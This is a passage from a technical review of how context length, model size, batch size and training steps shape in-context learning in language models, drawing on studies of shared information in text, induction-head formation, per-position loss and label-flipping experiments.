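Correlations between pairs of tokens can also be a misleading measure of how much distant text matters. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. Tokens a thousand places apart are perfectly correlated, yet a reader needs only the previous token to predict the next. Chen and colleagues also constructed two artificial datasets in which pairwise correlations faded at the same rate, but distant parts of the sequence shared much more information in one than in the other. In real text, several distant words may be informative together even when none is informative alone.

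This doesn't refute the horizon theory, which uses correlations to estimate when a model can start learning from tokens at a given distance, not how much there is to learn. But Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that a model that could detect more complicated patterns directly might need less data than the formula suggests. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks, an older architecture, can do better than the pairwise argument allows.

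Chen and colleagues prefer to measure the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text, which is the total number of nats an ideal reader would save in predicting the second block by knowing the first. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed that the total entropy of a text grows as a power of its length, L^h, with h at about 0.5. His evidence went up to only 100 characters. If this held at all lengths, the average uncertainty per token would fall towards zero, and a reader with enough context could predict almost everything. The relaxed Hilberg conjecture applies the power law only to the information that the two halves of a text share, so each new token can still have some uncertainty that no amount of context would remove.

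This conjecture is closely related to the entropy exponent g. If H_n approaches its limit as n^−g, the information shared by the two halves of a text of length L should grow as L^(1−g). The values of g from TinyStories and WikiText therefore imply growth exponents of about 0.68 and 0.74.

Chen and colleagues estimated shared information in real text by using Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in for the ideal reader. They computed the model's total loss on the second part of passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919, with and without the first part. The second part often starts in the middle of a sentence, which makes its opening unusually hard to predict without context, so they corrected the loss on its first two tokens using counts of token pairs. As a check, they also compared the loss on the second part after its true first part with the loss after the first part of another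 passage.

Shared information grew as a power law over thousands of tokens by both methods. For passages split into unequal parts, the exponent ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the text, the split and the method. The values implied by the entropy exponents fall inside this range, even though they come from much smaller models and contexts of only a few tokens. Chen and colleagues think the true exponent is higher than their estimates, because a model is more likely to miss information in long passages than in short ones.

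With h at 0.7, doubling the length of both halves increases the shared information by about 62 per cent, but the shared information per predicted token falls by 19 per cent because there are twice as many tokens to predict. Distant text therefore still helps prediction, but the average benefit per token shrinks with each doubling.

Their comparison of models also gives some of the most direct evidence about size. They measured less shared information in long passages from the old books with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 405-billion-parameter model, meaning that reading the first part of a passage improved the smaller model's predictions of the second part by fewer nats. This is what one would expect if larger models gained more from distant text, but the two models may differ in more than size. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller one trained on less high-quality long text. They also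 measured less shared information with DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model, than with the largest Llama, and suggest that this is partly because DeepSeek's developers let tokens attend to unrelated documents in the same training sequence.

### The memory that a model needs

A model that reads left to right can use earlier text only through what it has stored about that text. Chen and colleagues prove that the information a model can carry from one half of a text to the other is limited by the size of this store, plus a small allowance for the current token. To capture all the information the halves share as the text gets longer, the store must grow at least as fast as L^h. They call this the L²M condition, short for long-context language modeling. With h at 0.7, going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens would require a store about 11 times as large.

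An ordinary transformer meets the condition at any size because it stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows in proportion to the text. Mamba, a state space model, compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The only way to enlarge that state is to use a larger model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known probabilities, which let them measure each model's excess loss directly. In GPT-2-style transformers, the excess was about the same at every position up to 4,096 tokens. In small Mamba models it grew with position, and only much larger ones came close to the transformers. They also trained both kinds of model on old books. A 125-million-parameter transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba did about equally well at the beginning of a sequence, but the transformer did better later on. A 790-million-parameter Mamba did better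 than a 355-million-parameter transformer at early positions, but not at later ones.

The proof gives a clear reason for late predictions to gain more from extra parameters in models with a fixed-size state, but not in ordinary transformers. A small transformer has enough room to store a long text, although it may not have learned to retrieve the relevant parts.

### Language, video and images

Kaplan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the power law they saw in loss by position came from language or from the transformer itself. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) helped to answer this later the same year in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, where they trained transformers on images, video and other kinds of data. In video, the loss per frame followed a power law plus a constant, as the loss per token does in language. In images, the loss didn't follow this pattern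 and was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture.

Because transformers produced both patterns, the power law must come largely from the data. In text and video, the most useful context is often the most recent. The image models process a picture row by row, with three colour values for each pixel. In an image 32 pixels wide, the pixel directly above the current one is 96 tokens back, and the pixel processed just before the start of a row is on the opposite side of the picture. A later position in an image therefore doesn't just have more of the same kind of context.

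By contrast, the power laws for model size and computation held for every kind of data that Henighan and colleagues tried. Forecasters therefore have more reason to expect improvement with size to carry over to a new kind of data than to expect a context exponent to carry over. For example, the exponent for books might not apply to computer code, where a function may depend on a definition thousands of lines away and on very little in between.

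In the video and image experiments, models with about 10,000 parameters also did worse than the trend for their size when sequences ran to 3,000 tokens or more. Henighan and colleagues speculate that a model struggles to attend to a context about as long as its number of parameters. Every current language model has far more parameters than tokens in its context.

### Separate fits for short and long contexts

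The horizon theory covers data and the L²M condition covers memory. An experiment that varied both parameters and data comes from Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained an ordinary transformer and six hybrids, in which half the layers use a cheaper substitute for full attention. Each came in four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters without embeddings, and trained on between 100 and 1,000 tokens per parameter. The training context was 16,000 tokens throughout. For each architecture, they fitted

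loss = a × N^−p + b × D^−q,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They did this once for ordinary loss on web pages averaging about 500 tokens, and again for a long-context loss, the logarithm of LongPPL, on government reports averaging about 13,300 tokens.

The long-context loss is an average over selected tokens. To choose them, the researchers ran another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each report in full and in short chunks. They kept a token if that model's loss on it was below 2 nats with the full report and more than 2 nats lower than with the short chunk. They kept an average of 78 tokens per report.

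Ordinary loss was nearly the same in all seven architectures. Long-context loss differed widely after little training, but the differences shrank as training continued. The results for one of the smallest hybrids, a 15-million-parameter model that uses a method called Gated DeltaNet, show how differently the two losses respond to more data:

| Training tokens per parameter | Ordinary loss | Long-context loss |
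|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| 200 | 4.18 | 3.22 |
| 300 | 4.11 | 2.80 |
| 400 | 4.07 | 2.61 |
| 500 | 4.03 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.94 | 2.40 |

Qiao and colleagues left the first row out of their long-context fits because such short training gives unstable results. From 200 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, ordinary loss fell by 0.24 nats and long-context loss by 0.82. A power law with no floor fitted to those two points has an exponent of about 0.04 for ordinary loss and 0.18 for long-context loss.

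The larger exponent for long-context predictions shrinks as training data increases, which weakens the evidence that these predictions gain more from data. It is about 0.30 between 200 and 400 tokens per parameter, but 0.07 between 500 and 1,000, compared with 0.03 for ordinary loss. In that later range, the two losses fall by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.09 nats. Most of the extra gain seems to come from the period when the model first learns to find distant information, so extrapolating from the early exponent would greatly overestimate the benefit of further training.

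The researchers' choice of tokens also favours a steep fall. They chose only tokens that a good model can predict well from the full text, so the floor on the loss is low and a weak model has a lot of room to improve. The web pages, by contrast, contain many tokens that nobody could predict. The selected tokens make up about 0.6 per cent of the average report, so a gain of 0.82 nats on them lowers the average loss over the whole report by only about 0.005 nats.

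The hybrids also provide evidence about why models learn to use distant text late. In some of them, half the layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Those with a 2,048-token window learned to retrieve distant information more slowly than those with a 128-token window. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". Their explanation is that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the full-attention layers use more distant text. In the models with a 2,048-token window, the head that did most of the retrieval got little effective training in the first 1,500 steps or so, although other heads in the same model were not delayed. This fits the idea that models learn nearby patterns first and that distant ones matter for the loss mainly where nearby text isn't enough.

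The researchers compared two ordinary transformers, one with 217 million parameters in total and one with 665 million, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. On 19 tests with short inputs, average accuracy was 38.1 per cent for the smaller model and 40.5 per cent for the larger. On the long-context test RULER, it was 25.1 per cent for the smaller and 47.2 per cent for the larger. A hybrid with a 128-token window gained less on RULER from the same increase in size, going from 35.3 to 46.1 per cent. Percentage points on different tests aren't comparable in the way that nats are, and both models scored close to chance on some of the short tests. Still, the results are in the direction one would expect if size helped more with distant text.

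### When stored knowledge does the work

If larger models already store much of the information a long text provides, the gap between small and large models should narrow later in the text instead of widening.

Excess loss can describe both this effect and the effect of a longer horizon. A model with little stored knowledge has a large excess early in a text, which shrinks as the text supplies the missing facts. This raises its in-context learning score. A model with a short horizon has a large excess late in the text, because the floor falls faster than the model's loss, and this lowers its score. Scaling up reduces both kinds of excess, so the added knowledge lowers the score while the longer horizon raises it. The nearly constant score that Olsson and colleagues found could mean that neither effect is large after the 50th token, or that they roughly cancel out.

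Stored knowledge can replace context only up to a point, because the floor itself falls as the context grows. The comparison between the two Llama models is also some evidence against replacement being the main effect at long range. The larger model saved more nats by reading the first part of a passage, when it should have saved fewer if stored knowledge had made that part less useful. However, both models may have trained on some of the old books. A model that has memorised a book can use the first part to recognise it and then recall what comes next, so its stored knowledge makes the context more valuable. The larger model's advantage may therefore come partly from having memorised more books.

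The long-context loss used by Qiao and colleagues cannot answer the question either. It includes only tokens that Llama 3.1 8B predicts much better with the full text than with a short chunk. This excludes most tokens that the model could have predicted from its own knowledge, which are the tokens where stored knowledge would replace context.

Researchers could test this better by giving models of several sizes the same long texts in two versions, the original and a copy with names, dates and places consistently replaced by invented ones. Stored facts would help little with the altered copy, so if the gap between small and large models still widened with position there, the larger models would have to be making better use of distant text. If the gap widened only in the original, the apparent gain from context would mostly come from the larger models recognising things they had already learned.

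## What training steps and data per batch do

More training steps and larger batches both give a model more text, but they can affect in-context learning differently. Researchers have measured fairly well when induction heads form. The evidence on whether in-context learning keeps improving after it appears is more mixed, and depends on whether researchers measure loss or task performance.

### When induction heads form

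Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that predicts when induction heads emerge, using only batch size and context length. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also used public checkpoints of six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

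To date the heads, they gave each checkpoint the repeated-sequence test from Olsson and colleagues and recorded the score of its best head. This score stays flat, rises sharply and then levels off. They fitted three straight lines to it and took the point where the first two meet, so their date marks the start of the rise. For 35 models in which induction heads formed, the number of steps before that point is roughly

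steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per batch, C is the context length and e^13.26 is about 574,000.

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 sequences and 780 for batches of 512. The larger batch cuts the number of steps by 72 per cent, but each step uses 32 times as much text, so the number of tokens rises from about 46 million to 410 million. In general, doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by 23 per cent and raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context cuts steps by 35 per cent and raises tokens by 30 per cent. Larger batches therefore make induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens.

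Context length (C) probably has a larger exponent than batch size (B) because longer passages contain more repetition. If only the number of tokens per batch mattered, the two exponents would be equal. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 17 per cent of the tokens in a 64-token sequence had already appeared in it, compared with 46 per cent in a 1,024-token sequence. A repeated token began a repeated pair 7 per cent of the time in the short sequences and 14 per cent of the time in the long ones. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads.

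Another experiment kept the batch size and context length fixed and varied only the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition had no significant effect on when the heads started to develop, but it made them develop faster after that and end up stronger.

For six of the configurations, they trained the 50-million-parameter model three times. The measured values in this table are averages over those runs:

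| Sequences per batch | Context length | Steps from the formula | Measured steps | Measured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula gets the order right and is usually within about 35 per cent of the measured number of steps. The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens, but this overstates the fit. Both token counts equal steps × B × C, and the experimenters chose B and C, so much of the agreement is automatic. In a fairer test, predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation.

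Part of the apparent effect of batch size and context length may come from learning-rate warm-up, the early period when the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Warm-up took up 1 per cent of each model's training steps. All the models trained on 1 billion tokens, so those with small batches and short contexts had far more warm-up steps. Warm-up lasted about 9,800 steps in the first row of the table, nearly half the steps before induction heads appeared, and 19 steps in the last row.

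### Whether model size changes the timing

Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Their estimate is close to zero, but its 95 per cent interval includes a near doubling or near halving of the number of steps over that range. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models with the same batch size and context length. The result is good evidence against a large effect of size, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

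It also helps explain why Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in the same narrow window in models of very different sizes. Those models shared a context length and, at least early in training, a batch size. If model size has little effect, they should all have reached the phase change after about the same number of tokens.

### Why larger batches ended with weaker heads

By the end of training, the models with larger batches had weaker induction heads, probably because they had far fewer updates left after the heads appeared. With a context of 1,024 tokens, 1 billion tokens provide about 61,000 steps with batches of 16 sequences, but only 1,900 with batches of 512. With batches of 16, induction heads appeared after about 3,200 steps, which left 58,000 steps to strengthen them. With batches of 512, they appeared after about 810 steps, which left 1,100, and the learning rate was also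 well past its peak by then.

So the weaker heads don't show that large batches do lasting harm. Training the model with the largest batches for 61,000 steps also would have required 32 billion tokens.

Here too, whether the model appears to learn to copy depends on the measure. With batches of 512, its accuracy at repeating random tokens hardly improved, but the correct token rose abruptly in its ranking of possible next tokens, though not often to first place.

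### Critical batch size

Each training step updates the weights using an estimate of how they should change to reduce the loss. The estimate comes from a sample of text, so it is noisy, and a larger batch makes it more accurate. While the noise is large, doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps needed, so training uses few extra tokens overall. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch again produces nearly the same update from twice as many tokens. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two regimes.

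Kaplan and colleagues used a simple relation for the number of steps needed to reach a given loss:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B).

S_min is the number of steps training would take with an extremely large batch. At the critical batch size, B_crit, training takes twice that many steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

The same relation roughly describes when induction heads appear. With S_min at 740 steps and B_crit at 54 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicts 3,240, 1,050 and 820 steps for batches of 16, 128 and 512 sequences, compared with measured values of 3,200, 970 and 810. This is a weak test because two adjustable constants can easily fit three points. The saved checkpoints were also far apart, with those on either side of the measured 970 steps at about 760 and 1,530. Still, the choice between the relation and the power law matters for large batches. For batches of 2,048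 sequences, the relation predicts about 760 steps and the power law only 460.

Final loss was also lowest at a similar batch size. After 1 billion tokens with a context of 1,024, batches of 64 sequences, or about 66,000 tokens, gave the lowest loss, and both smaller and larger batches did worse. Aoyama and colleagues compare this to a critical batch size, above which the model gets too few updates. Smaller batches may have done worse because every run used the same peak learning rate, which could easily be too high for very noisy updates. The researchers measured these losses on 64-token pieces of text so that every model had the same information. The result therefore doesn't show which batch size is best for using a long context.

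The critical batch size also grows as the loss falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues found that it roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13 per cent, and that model size affects it only through the loss. By their fit, it is about 100,000 tokens at a loss of 5 nats and about 1 million at 3 nats. Induction heads form early, while the loss is still high, so a batch of several million tokens may be reasonable for most of a long run but much larger than the model can use efficiently when these heads are forming.

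### A test on Anthropic's models

The 2022 Anthropic models can be used to test the formula outside the range of its data. They had a context of 8,192 tokens and used about 1 million tokens per step, or 128 sequences. For these values, the formula puts the phase change at about 360 steps, or roughly 0.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues reported that it took place between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, about 7 to 13 times as many. Neither paper makes this comparison.

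The two teams used different markers, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. The formula predicts when attention starts to rise, while the Anthropic window covers the whole jump in the in-context learning score. Even the start of that window comes after nearly seven times as many tokens as the formula predicts. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for when models begin to repeat random tokens accurately, which tends to happen slightly later. For the Anthropic models, this second formula predicts about 0.54 billion tokens.

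The long context may explain more. In the table above, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens saved 11 per cent of the steps, whereas the formula predicts 35 per cent. The researchers also saw signs that induction heads formed later at their longest contexts, perhaps because a head has more earlier tokens to search through. If contexts beyond 1,024 tokens saved no steps, the measured 970 steps for batches of 128 would be the better basis for the estimate. That would put the start at about 1 billion tokens, which is still too early.

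Warm-up could account for some of the rest, because it makes early updates smaller and so could delay the phase change. If it lasted 2,000 steps, for example, the learning rate would have averaged only 9 per cent of its peak over the first 360. Olsson and colleagues checked that the phase change didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate, including the end of warm-up, but that check doesn't rule out such a delay. The two groups also used different text, which may have contained different amounts of repetition.

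The formula is therefore more useful for comparing similar training runs than for predicting when induction heads will form. Someone who knows when they formed in one run can use it to estimate the effect of a moderate change in batch size. The constant e^13.26 seems to depend on training details that the formula leaves out.

### Improvement on tasks after the heads form

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tracks performance on six kinds of task through the training of the Pythia models. In four of them, the prompts are mostly random tokens, so a model can hardly have memorised the answers. In the simplest, the model has to continue a random sequence that appeared earlier. In a harder version, different random tokens interrupt the sequence each time. In the third, the model has to pick out the token at a certain position in a list, and in the fourth, it has to label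 a list by whether it contains a certain token.

The remaining tasks also draw on stored knowledge. One gives examples of word translation and then a new word to translate. In the other, two countries have hypothetically switched capitals. If Canada's capital is now Berlin, for instance, the model has to answer that Germany's is Ottawa, a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

With more training, performance improved gradually and predictably on complex tasks but seemed to jump on easier pattern-matching tasks. Niu and colleagues suspect that some of these jumps look abrupt only because the saved checkpoints are too far apart to show the steps in between. The gap between easy and hard versions of the same task usually persisted throughout training.

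These results are consistent with models learning to copy early and developing harder uses of context over a much longer period. They don't show that the model saves more nats by reading its context, since a model can also improve at translation by learning more vocabulary. Vocabulary learning is a weaker explanation for the tasks built from random tokens, though even there the model's ability to follow a pattern declined when the pattern used rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against models applying a fully general copying rule.

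To find a smoother sign of progress, they also estimated how many dimensions of a model's internal state carry the answer to a prompt. This number rose early in training, then fell and levelled off, and different tasks came to share more of the same dimensions. The pattern was predictable even for tasks on which accuracy seemed to jump.

### Loss falls about equally at all positions

The loss on ordinary text gives a different impression. The team behind *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* trained models with between 10 million and 6.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each, and followed the loss at every position in 1,024-token sequences. At almost every checkpoint, the paper's reciprocal law closely matched the loss at position i:

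L_i = a₀ / (1 + a₁ × i) + a₂.

Here a₂ is the level that the loss approaches late in the sequence, a₀ is roughly how far above that level the loss starts, and a₁ determines how quickly it falls with position. All three change early in training. After what the paper calls the separation point, a₀ and a₁ barely change, and nearly all the improvement comes from a₂. Since a₂ is the same at every position, further training then lowers the loss by nearly the same amount throughout the sequence.

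This would keep the in-context learning score constant, because a₂ cancels out:

L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ = a₀ / (1 + 50a₁) − a₀ / (1 + 500a₁).

For example, if a₀ is 5 nats and a₁ is 0.2, the score is about 0.4 nats whether a₂ is 3 or 2.

But the researchers partly built this result into their law. The fitted values of a₀ and a₁ kept fluctuating, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting the first token without context, so they held both fixed after the separation point. The measured losses, which they also traced by position, are better evidence. Late in training, these losses tended to decrease uniformly across positions in all their settings. This supports the plateau that Olsson and colleagues found, and it comes from a different team's models, trained on far more tokens than the phase change needs. However, Kapl and colleagues saw the score fall during training in their 2026 models, so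 the question isn't settled.

The late fall in a₂ closely followed the learning rate, which decayed on a cosine schedule. The loss at a late checkpoint therefore depends on both the number of training steps and how far the learning rate has fallen. Two models trained for the same number of steps may not be comparable if one has finished its schedule and the other is halfway through.

The law forecast average loss within a run well. It used the first 10 per cent of training to predict most of the later variation in the loss of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, while a simple power law did worse than a constant guess.

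### Smooth curves made of separate steps

A gradual improvement in average loss can hide many sudden ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly measured its loss on the same individual tokens from a validation set. For a typical token, the loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short period and then stayed low. They described this with an S-shaped curve:

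loss = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))],

where t is the amount of training and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is the middle of the drop, and λ sets how steep it is. Suppose a token's loss falls by 5 nats, centred on 40 billion tokens of training, with λ at 0.5 per billion. Then 80 per cent of the fall happens within about 9 billion tokens.

The drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer learned late. By combining a typical drop with this spread of learning times, the researchers closely reproduced how quickly average loss fell during training. This also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model. Their experiments included more than 100 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Predictions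 of the same token also tended to improve at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend mostly on the text.

Validation loss fell 11 per cent faster when the learning times were used to give more weight to training samples whose tokens the model was likely to learn in a chosen period.

Wang and colleagues' account is one possible explanation for why the score can stay flat while a model's use of context keeps changing. If the tokens that improve late in training are spread evenly through documents, the loss falls equally at the 50th and 500th positions. The score would rise only if enough of them came late in a document. Wang and colleagues didn't set out to measure in-context learning, and their main results don't separate tokens that depend on context from tokens the model can predict from stored knowledge. Researchers could test the explanation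 by recording, for each token, both its learning time and how much its loss increases when they remove the distant context.

### What a solvable model predicts

The effects of training steps, model size and context length are hard to separate in language models. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Each context contains pairs of inputs and outputs. An input is a list of D numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them, with new weights in every context. The model has to work out the weights from these pairs and predict the output for a new input.

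The models use linear attention, which omits the softmax function that ordinary attention uses to divide weight among earlier tokens. After training, a model with several layers in effect runs gradient descent on the examples in its context, one step per layer, without changing its own parameters.

Whether more layers help depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in every direction, one layer is enough when the context contains far more than D examples. Extra layers help when there are fewer examples, especially when there are close to D. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but in the same way in every context, the model can store this pattern in its parameters and correct for it. One layer is then enough for very long contexts, but the model does worse on inputs with a different pattern.

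In the third case, the directions in which the inputs vary change from one context to the next, so the model can't store a correction and has to learn a more general method. Suppose each layer removes all of the error in one direction but only 10 per cent of the error in another, where the inputs vary less. Then 90 per cent of the second error remains after one layer, 35 per cent after ten and 0.5 per cent after 50. Adding layers therefore helps even when the context contains unlimited examples.

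For this case, Bordelon and colleagues derive a law with a separate term for each resource:

loss ≈ c₁ × steps^(−β/(2+β)) + c₂ × width^(−νβ) + c₃ × depth^(−β) + c₄ × examples^(−νβ).

The constants β and ν describe how the difficulty of the problem is spread over the directions. If β is 1 and ν is 2, halving the first term takes eight times as many training steps, but halving the third takes only twice the depth. Improving one resource alone eventually stops helping because the other terms remain. For example, more training can't make up for too few layers, and a longer context can't make up for too little training.

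This law doesn't include batch size because its derivation assumes updates without sampling noise. The researchers also analysed training with batches in the simplest case, where variation is equal in every direction. There, the total number of contexts the model needs (batch size × steps) grows in proportion to D, which suggests that steps and batch size can largely replace each other. The trade-off is much weaker for induction heads in language models, where doubling the batch size reduces the steps needed by only 23 per cent.

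Even within this theory, the exponent for training steps depends on how the model is set up. Training the attention weights separately instead of as one combined matrix raised the exponent from 1/3 to 5/7 for β = 1, but left the exponent for depth unchanged. There is little reason to expect the exponent for steps to carry over to a language model with a different architecture and optimiser.

*A Solvable Attention for Neural Scaling Laws* (Lyu, Wang and Zhu, 2025) reports a related result for linear attention on another simple regression problem. Loss fell with training time much as it does in other architectures when every task had the same context length, but this relation changed when context lengths varied across tasks according to a power law.

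These regression models leave out much of what makes language difficult. The examples in a regression context all follow one rule, and their order doesn't matter. In a document, recent words usually help more than distant ones, and only a few earlier words may matter for the next prediction. Regression also doesn't require recalling facts or copying names. Bordelon and colleagues did find that depth helped in models with ordinary softmax attention, but they tested these on regression too. The theory is most useful as evidence that the value of depth, steps and context can depend on how varied the training tasks are, and it can't be used to predict how much a language model will gain from any of them.

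### Batch size at equal loss

None of these studies isolates the effect of batch size on final in-context learning by comparing models at equal loss. A model trained with large batches and too few updates predicts worse in general, so if its in-context learning is also worse, the reason may only be that it is at an earlier stage of training.

Aoyama and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so those with larger batches had fewer updates and ended with different losses. They explicitly leave open whether models that form induction heads earlier end up with different in-context learning. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) instead let the total amount of data grow with batch size. They trained simple linear classifiers with between 50 and 2,000 tasks per batch, for at most 1,000 steps. Over a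 full run, the largest batches provided 2 million tasks and the smallest 50,000, so any advantage of the larger batches could come from the extra data.

A better experiment would train the same language model with several batch sizes, choosing a suitable learning rate for each. Every run would end at the same average loss on the same test text, with its learning-rate schedule complete, since a falling learning rate lowers the loss by itself. Researchers could then compare the models' loss at each token position and their few-shot accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. If these matched, batch size would affect how fast a model learns to use its context and how much compute that takes, but not how well it uses context once trained.

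## Whether more context and larger models improve learning on tasks

A falling loss doesn't by itself show that a model can learn a task from its input. Given labelled film reviews in a prompt, the model may only recognise sentiment analysis, which appeared many times in its training data. Or it may learn from the examples how the labels relate to the reviews, which would also help with a task that was not in its training data. Scale seems to affect these two abilities differently.

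### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these abilities task recognition and task learning. They separated the two by changing the labels in the examples. Examples with random labels still show what kind of text to expect and which answers are possible, so a model can recognise the task, but they contain no rule to learn. With abstract labels, such as 0 and 1 instead of "negative" and "positive", the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of text. They also removed the instructions from these prompts, and they reassigned the labels for every question because models tend to associate 0 with "negative".

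"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. When the examples were labeled at random, accuracy was about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above guessing after eight of these examples. When each correct label was consistently replaced with an abstract symbol, such as a number or letter, extra examples helped the large models a lot but barely helped the small ones. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with the symbols as with the normal labels, though the largest LLaMA model did not.

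This suggests that the widening few-shot gap in GPT-3 came at least partly from better task learning. But abstract labels don't require much learning. If a model can already tell positive reviews from negative ones, it only has to learn one bit of information, which is which label goes with which kind of review. Pan and colleagues accept that learning these labels might be an advanced form of recognition. Accuracy with abstract labels also rose more slowly with model size on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

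Task recognition and task learning can also compete during pretraining, and *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* reports that in-context learning was worse when they competed more strongly. In the same paper, two small models combined adaptively outperformed one with more than twice their parameters.

### Labels that contradict what the model knows

Swapping the labels makes the examples contradict what the model knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 32 examples with every label reversed, so that positive reviews were marked "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model would score well above 50 per cent if it ignored the examples and well below if it followed them.

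The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 over six tasks fell from 90.3 per cent with normal labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. No GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell clearly below 50 per cent with reversed labels. This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how large text-davinci-002 was or exactly how its training differed.

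Google's PaLM models allow a fairer comparison, since the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. The larger models followed reversed labels more, and accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models then did no better than chance, while the largest did much better. On a hate-speech test, performance jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Each task had only 100 questions, so a score near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 5 points.

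Instruction fine-tuning, which turns PaLM into Flan-PaLM without changing its size, made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to override the usual meaning of familiar ones. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the ordinary PaLM of that size. On reversed labels, however, Flan-PaLM never fell below chance. Most models in use today have had instruction fine-tuning, so the PaLM trend may not carry over to them.

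More examples can also help a model learn labels that contradict their usual meanings. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as their contexts could hold. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues could use many more examples because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens. They rotated the labels on sentences from financial news, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". Accuracy was poor with a few examples but approached its normal level with around 2,000. The model's confidence in its answers first dropped and then rose sharply.

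### False claims and irrelevant words

A model that learns from its context can also pick up things it should ignore. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour a word just because it appeared earlier. They put a short text before a factual question such as "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how much it raised the logit of a wrong answer. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Adding x to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^x against any token whose logit stays the same.

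The table shows how much the logit of the wrong answer rose in the smallest and largest of seven Cerebras-GPT models. The exponents come from power laws in the number of parameters.

| Text before the question | Example | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related true statement | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.13 |
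| Random word | "Calculator." | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

The false claim multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 16,000 in the smallest model and by 10 in the largest. The random word multiplied its own odds by 2.3 in the smallest model and by 7.2 in the largest. True but irrelevant sentences also had a stronger effect in larger models, with an exponent of 0.09. Larger models were therefore better at rejecting false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words.

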